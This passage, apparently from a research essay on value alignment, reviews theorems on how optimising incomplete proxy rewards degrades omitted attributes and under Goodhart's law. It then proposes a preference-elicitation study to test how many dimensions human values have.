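In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model a person who cares about L attributes of the world and prefers more of each. Resources are limited, so beyond some point the world can have more of one attribute only by having less of another. A robot maximises a fixed proxy that increases with some of the attributes and ignores at least one. They prove that if the world settles into a final state, every attribute the proxy ignores ends at its lowest possible value.

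This may be tolerable if the lowest value isn't very low. It isn't tolerable under the theorem's two conditions, because the robot then eventually takes the person to or below any given level of utility, however bad. The first condition is that an omitted attribute can fall far enough. The second is that, for every level of utility, the feasible states at least that good form a compact set, which roughly means that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or worse than that level. The second condition holds if every attribute has diminishing returns, utilities and costs add up across attributes, and the costs don't shrink towards zero.

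The compactness condition fails if a person is willing to swap attributes at a constant rate without limit. Suppose utility is s₁ + s₂ and resources limit s₁ + s₂ to 10. A robot could then keep raising s₁ and lowering s₂ by the same amount, and utility would stay at 10.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the theorem with a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. Suppose revenue and engagement each start at 2, and diversity and well-being each start at about 6.8, for a utility of 17.6. A system that maximises revenue plus engagement could first raise utility to 20, when all four attributes equal 5, but would then lower it to 14.1 as diversity and well-being fell to zero. The loss stops there because pushing an attribute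 below zero frees no more resources in this example. In the theorem, lowering an attribute always frees some, so the loss has no limit.

They also prove that a model with few attributes can remain useful if someone keeps revising it. If the robot wastes no resources and the proxy contains the attributes that currently matter most, small improvements in the proxy are real improvements. But with diminishing returns, an attribute matters more as it becomes scarce. A dimension that affects 2% of comparisons today could affect far more after a system has spent a year optimising the others, so a scree plot made beforehand would be out of date.

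The distribution of the model's errors also affects how hard a system can safely optimise. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) treat a measure as the true goal plus an independent error. Suppose the measure and the goal have a correlation of 0.99. If both the goal and the error are normally distributed, their formula implies that the measure still tracks the goal among the top one in 50 billion options. If the error follows a power law, in which extreme values are much more common, they suggest being no more selective than the top 14%. Selecting the top 1% safely would then require a correlation of 0.99995.

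In the clinic example, the errors depend on the goal, since noisy designs have both the largest errors and the lowest actual utilities. El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that when the spread of extreme errors depends on the goal, the harm from optimisation can grow without limit.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, calculate how much information about the true reward a learned one must contain to be safe for a highly capable agent. Their lower bound, in bits, is

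(1/p) × D(V, v).

Here p is the highest probability with which a capable agent could bring about any single outcome. V is the lowest acceptable value, and v is a number close to zero that reflects the results of optimising an arbitrary reward. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how different two probabilities are. With V at 0.5, v at 0.001 and p at one in a million, the bound is about 4 million bits. A pairwise comparison gives at most one bit, so 150 answers would be far too few.

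However, the theorem assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent, so that learning how good a clinic is reveals nothing about how good a library is. Zarncke's thesis is that a few dimensions connect all these rewards. Marklund and colleagues extend the theorem to clusters of outcomes that share a reward, but the clusters are still independent. Their bound shows how much it would take to specify values without any common structure, but it is not evidence that human values lack such structure.

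They also prove that a little information can help a less capable agent. For any nonzero amount of information, some learned reward combined with limited optimisation does better than an agent with no information, as long as some of the best uninformed policies can turn out better than others. The search through ten clinic designs is an example.

### A test that could separate the hypotheses

A test of Zarncke's thesis must be able to find hundreds of dimensions if they exist. Suppose that a thousand people compare two thousand options from ten areas of life, such as public spending, promises, family duties, medical care and privacy. Each person gives 850 answers: 600 for fitting, 100 for testing, and 150 for estimating the noise ceiling, from 50 questions asked three times each. At 15 seconds per answer, this takes about three and a half hours, which the researcher can spread over twenty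 short sessions to limit fatigue. The test questions give 100,000 answers in total, enough to measure average accuracy to within a few tenths of a percentage point.

The option descriptions should vary many attributes, perhaps sixty, independently of one another. The pooled answers then show how many attributes influence people's choices, while individual departures from the average show how many ways people differ.

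To test transfer, the researcher fits the model to eight areas of life and predicts answers in the other two, then repeats this with different areas left out. Ideally, the researcher does this with several sets of features, including hand-scored attributes and embeddings from language models of different sizes.

Half of the participants answer random questions, and the other half answer questions that an algorithm selects based on their earlier answers. Both groups are tested on random questions, because selected questions are mostly close calls and would make the model look worse than it is. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) proposes finding the features that the existing data leave underspecified and directing the person's attention to them. The method starts from a list of candidate features, so it can't be used to ask about a feature that isn't on the list.

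A researcher can expose such a feature by searching thousands of possible options for the one that the fitted model rates highest, and asking the person to compare it with an ordinary good one. In the clinic example, a search through a thousand designs produces a noisy one 96% of the time, so a single question would probably reveal the resident's concern for quiet. A set of a hundred random questions would have about a one in seven chance of never comparing a noisy design with a quiet one.

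Before recruiting anyone, the researcher should run the whole analysis on simulated respondents with 5, 10, 50 and 200 dimensions, and on others whose dimensions gradually decrease in size. The simulated respondents should be as inconsistent as real people, and some of their differences should be weak. If the analysis finds ten dimensions in respondents built with 200, finding ten in real people would be little evidence that they have only ten.

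Eldagla and colleagues' simulations show what else to control. All their artificial users judged the same pool of responses. If each user had judged only responses written for that user, a single shared direction separating tailored responses from the rest could have predicted the choices. They also kept every response to a test prompt out of training, so that the model couldn't memorise which ones won. Changing only the random starting point of the fit moved accuracy by about three percentage points, far more than the typical difference between penalty settings. Comparisons between values of k therefore need identical starting points or averages over many.

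The number of fitting answers matters because weak dimensions take longer to become useful. Suppose that the features are known and that knowing how a person differs from the average would improve log-loss by 0.2. Ten equal dimensions contribute 0.02 each, so each one repays the cost of estimating its weight, 1/(2N), after 25 answers. Two hundred equal dimensions contribute 0.001 each and don't repay it until 500, which is why a study that stopped at 150 answers could miss them all. A well-chosen penalty would make the change less abrupt. With 600 fitting answers, the hypotheses predict different patterns:

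| Measurement | About ten equal dimensions | Hundreds of equal dimensions | Gradual spectrum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap to a perfect model's log-loss | halves with each doubling of N | still large at 600 answers | falls by about 30% with each doubling of N |
| Number of dimensions that predicts best | settles near ten early | stays low, then rises steeply | keeps growing with N |
| Accuracy in new areas of life | almost as high as in familiar ones | close to that of the average person's weights | in between |
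| Reaction to optimised options | people accept them | people often reject them | people reject more of them as the search widens |

The entries for new areas and for optimised options are based on the assumption that those questions involve dimensions the earlier ones barely touched, which is more likely when there are many dimensions. The 30% figure is for the case where the importance of the jth dimension falls as 1/j². A faster decline would give results closer to those for ten equal dimensions.

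Some results might not fit any one column. If accuracy levelled off early but well below the ceiling, and rose further only when the researcher asked more questions on the same narrow topics, people would have many separate opinions that a few shared dimensions can't capture. If ten dimensions predicted every area of life almost up to the ceiling and people still rejected the optimised options, the model would be missing something that everyday choices rarely involve. The researcher could then ask those people what was wrong with the options, add the attributes they named and repeat the search.
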